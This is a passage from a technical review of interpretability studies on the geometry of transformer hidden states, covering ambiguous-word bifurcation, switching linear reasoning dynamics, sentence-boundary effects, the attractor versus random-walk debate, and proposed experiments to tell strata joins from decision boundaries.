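In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) put each of 15 ambiguous words in two sentences, with a different meaning in each, such as a river bank and a savings bank. In three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the representations of the two sentences began to separate at about 20 to 25% of the model's depth. By the last layer, they were 4.9 to 5.6 times as far apart as at the start. For unambiguous words in matching sentences, the distance grew to only 1.1 times its starting value.

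Pandey and colleagues call this a bifurcation, but a smooth surface should also show a gradual separation as attention brings in the different contexts. The numbers also need checking. The GPT-2 distances rise from 0.11 to 0.67, a factor of 6.1, not the reported 5.6. According to the text, the separation starts at about layer 5, which is 42% of GPT-2's depth, but the summary gives 22%. The caption of the main figure attributes its ratio to "mock data".

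Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final hidden state at the end of each sentence while eight models reasoned through standard test questions. This gave about 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next. A single linear rule for predicting the next state explained 51% of the variance. Switching between four linear rules, which Carson and Reisizadeh interpret as phases of reasoning, explained 68% on new examples.

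Several linear rules can also approximate one curved rule, much as short straight lines approximate a circle, so the improvement doesn't show that the space has four pieces. The researchers also left out the smallest steps, which could make the remaining ones look more abrupt. The rules depended heavily on the model. Those fitted to Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems explained 73% of the variance on that task for the same model, but 48% for Mistral-7B.

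A further experiment inserted misinformation into the reasoning of two models. Scores for how far a model accepted the false claim clustered near 0 and 1, and a version with three rules predicted the final outcome with 85 to 88% accuracy. This intervention on the text shows that a model can change its position sharply, but a decision boundary would produce the same two groups of scores.

*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) studied sentence endings in Qwen3-4B. The local dimension of the hidden states was highest at the last word of a sentence, where the path from token to token was also straightest. The largest step between hidden states and the peak in surprisal (how improbable the actual word was under the model) both came at the start of the next sentence.

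A junction between strata might look roughly like a peak in dimension followed by a large step. But word frequency might also contribute to the peak, because English sentences rarely end in "the" or "of", and dimension estimates tend to be lower for words that occur very often in the sample. The regressions controlled for grammatical dependencies, similarity to the preceding words and position in the text, but not for word frequency or part of speech. He and colleagues mention that each sentence might be a temporarily stable state, but they present this as provisional because they didn't measure stability.

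### Attractors or frequent paths

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) reject this view of generation in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe generation as a random walk on a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose links carry learned probabilities. The walk spends most of its time in dense regions because common phrases and associations make those regions probable. In their view, these regions are statistical aggregates that researchers mistake for attractors corresponding to concepts, and what stabilises is "a distribution, not a meaning".

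Hidden states may cluster simply because people write about some things more often than others. The graph also explains forking tokens well, since an early step limits where the walk can go next.

The argument is less convincing about hidden states. In dynamics, an attractor is a set of states that nearby states move towards, so we can look for one by perturbing a state and checking whether the effect dies out. Janiak and colleagues did something close to this, and in the flat stretches the effect mostly died out. A graph of tokens can't describe that result, because it has no states slightly away from a node. But their test covers a single pass through the layers, so it doesn't show that a text returns to its topic after a disturbance.

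The graph is also a loose description of generation. A model's next token depends on the whole context, so the nodes would have to be contexts, not tokens. Because the context grows with every step, the walk would never visit the same node twice. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the process ergodic, which roughly means that a long walk visits each region in fixed proportions, but this is hard to apply to a walk that never returns to a node. Dense regions can be identified only after deciding which contexts count as similar, for example by comparing their hidden states.

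### Telling a join from a decision boundary

Changing how a model uses its hidden states can move a decision boundary without moving a join between strata, which depends on where those states lie. For example, adding 0.1 to the logit of " spaceship" moves the boundary between the two token regions but doesn't move any of the hidden states that lead to that choice. Experiments that record only outputs therefore can't find a join.

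One could compare hidden states just before forking tokens with states at ordinary positions that have the same margin and entropy. The stratified account predicts that neighbourhoods near forks will more often mix pieces of different dimension. If forks are only decision boundaries, the two sets of neighbourhoods should look alike once the margins match. The comparison would need the usual controls for repeated words and uneven density, and should use no more than one state from each text.

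Ambiguous sentences offer another test. If the states for the two meanings of "bank" lie on pieces that touch at only a few points, sentences that gradually shift from one meaning to the other should produce states that crowd near those points. On a smooth surface, the states could cross the boundary anywhere. The test would also need to find a change in dimension where the states crowd, since crowding could also occur in the narrow parts of a smooth surface.

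The most direct test would be to replace a hidden state with a real one from another text. Researchers could compare pairs of replacements, one across a suspected join and the other on the same piece, that are equally far from the original state and change the current logits by similar amounts. If the join matters, crossing it should change the final answer more often than staying on the same piece. Real states would be better than mixtures of states, which may lie on neither piece.

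Bigelow and colleagues intervened by changing tokens, Zur and colleagues by steering hidden states, and Janiak and colleagues by replacing hidden states. None of them first located a join between strata and then moved a hidden state across it, so their results can't show that strata cause sudden changes of meaning.
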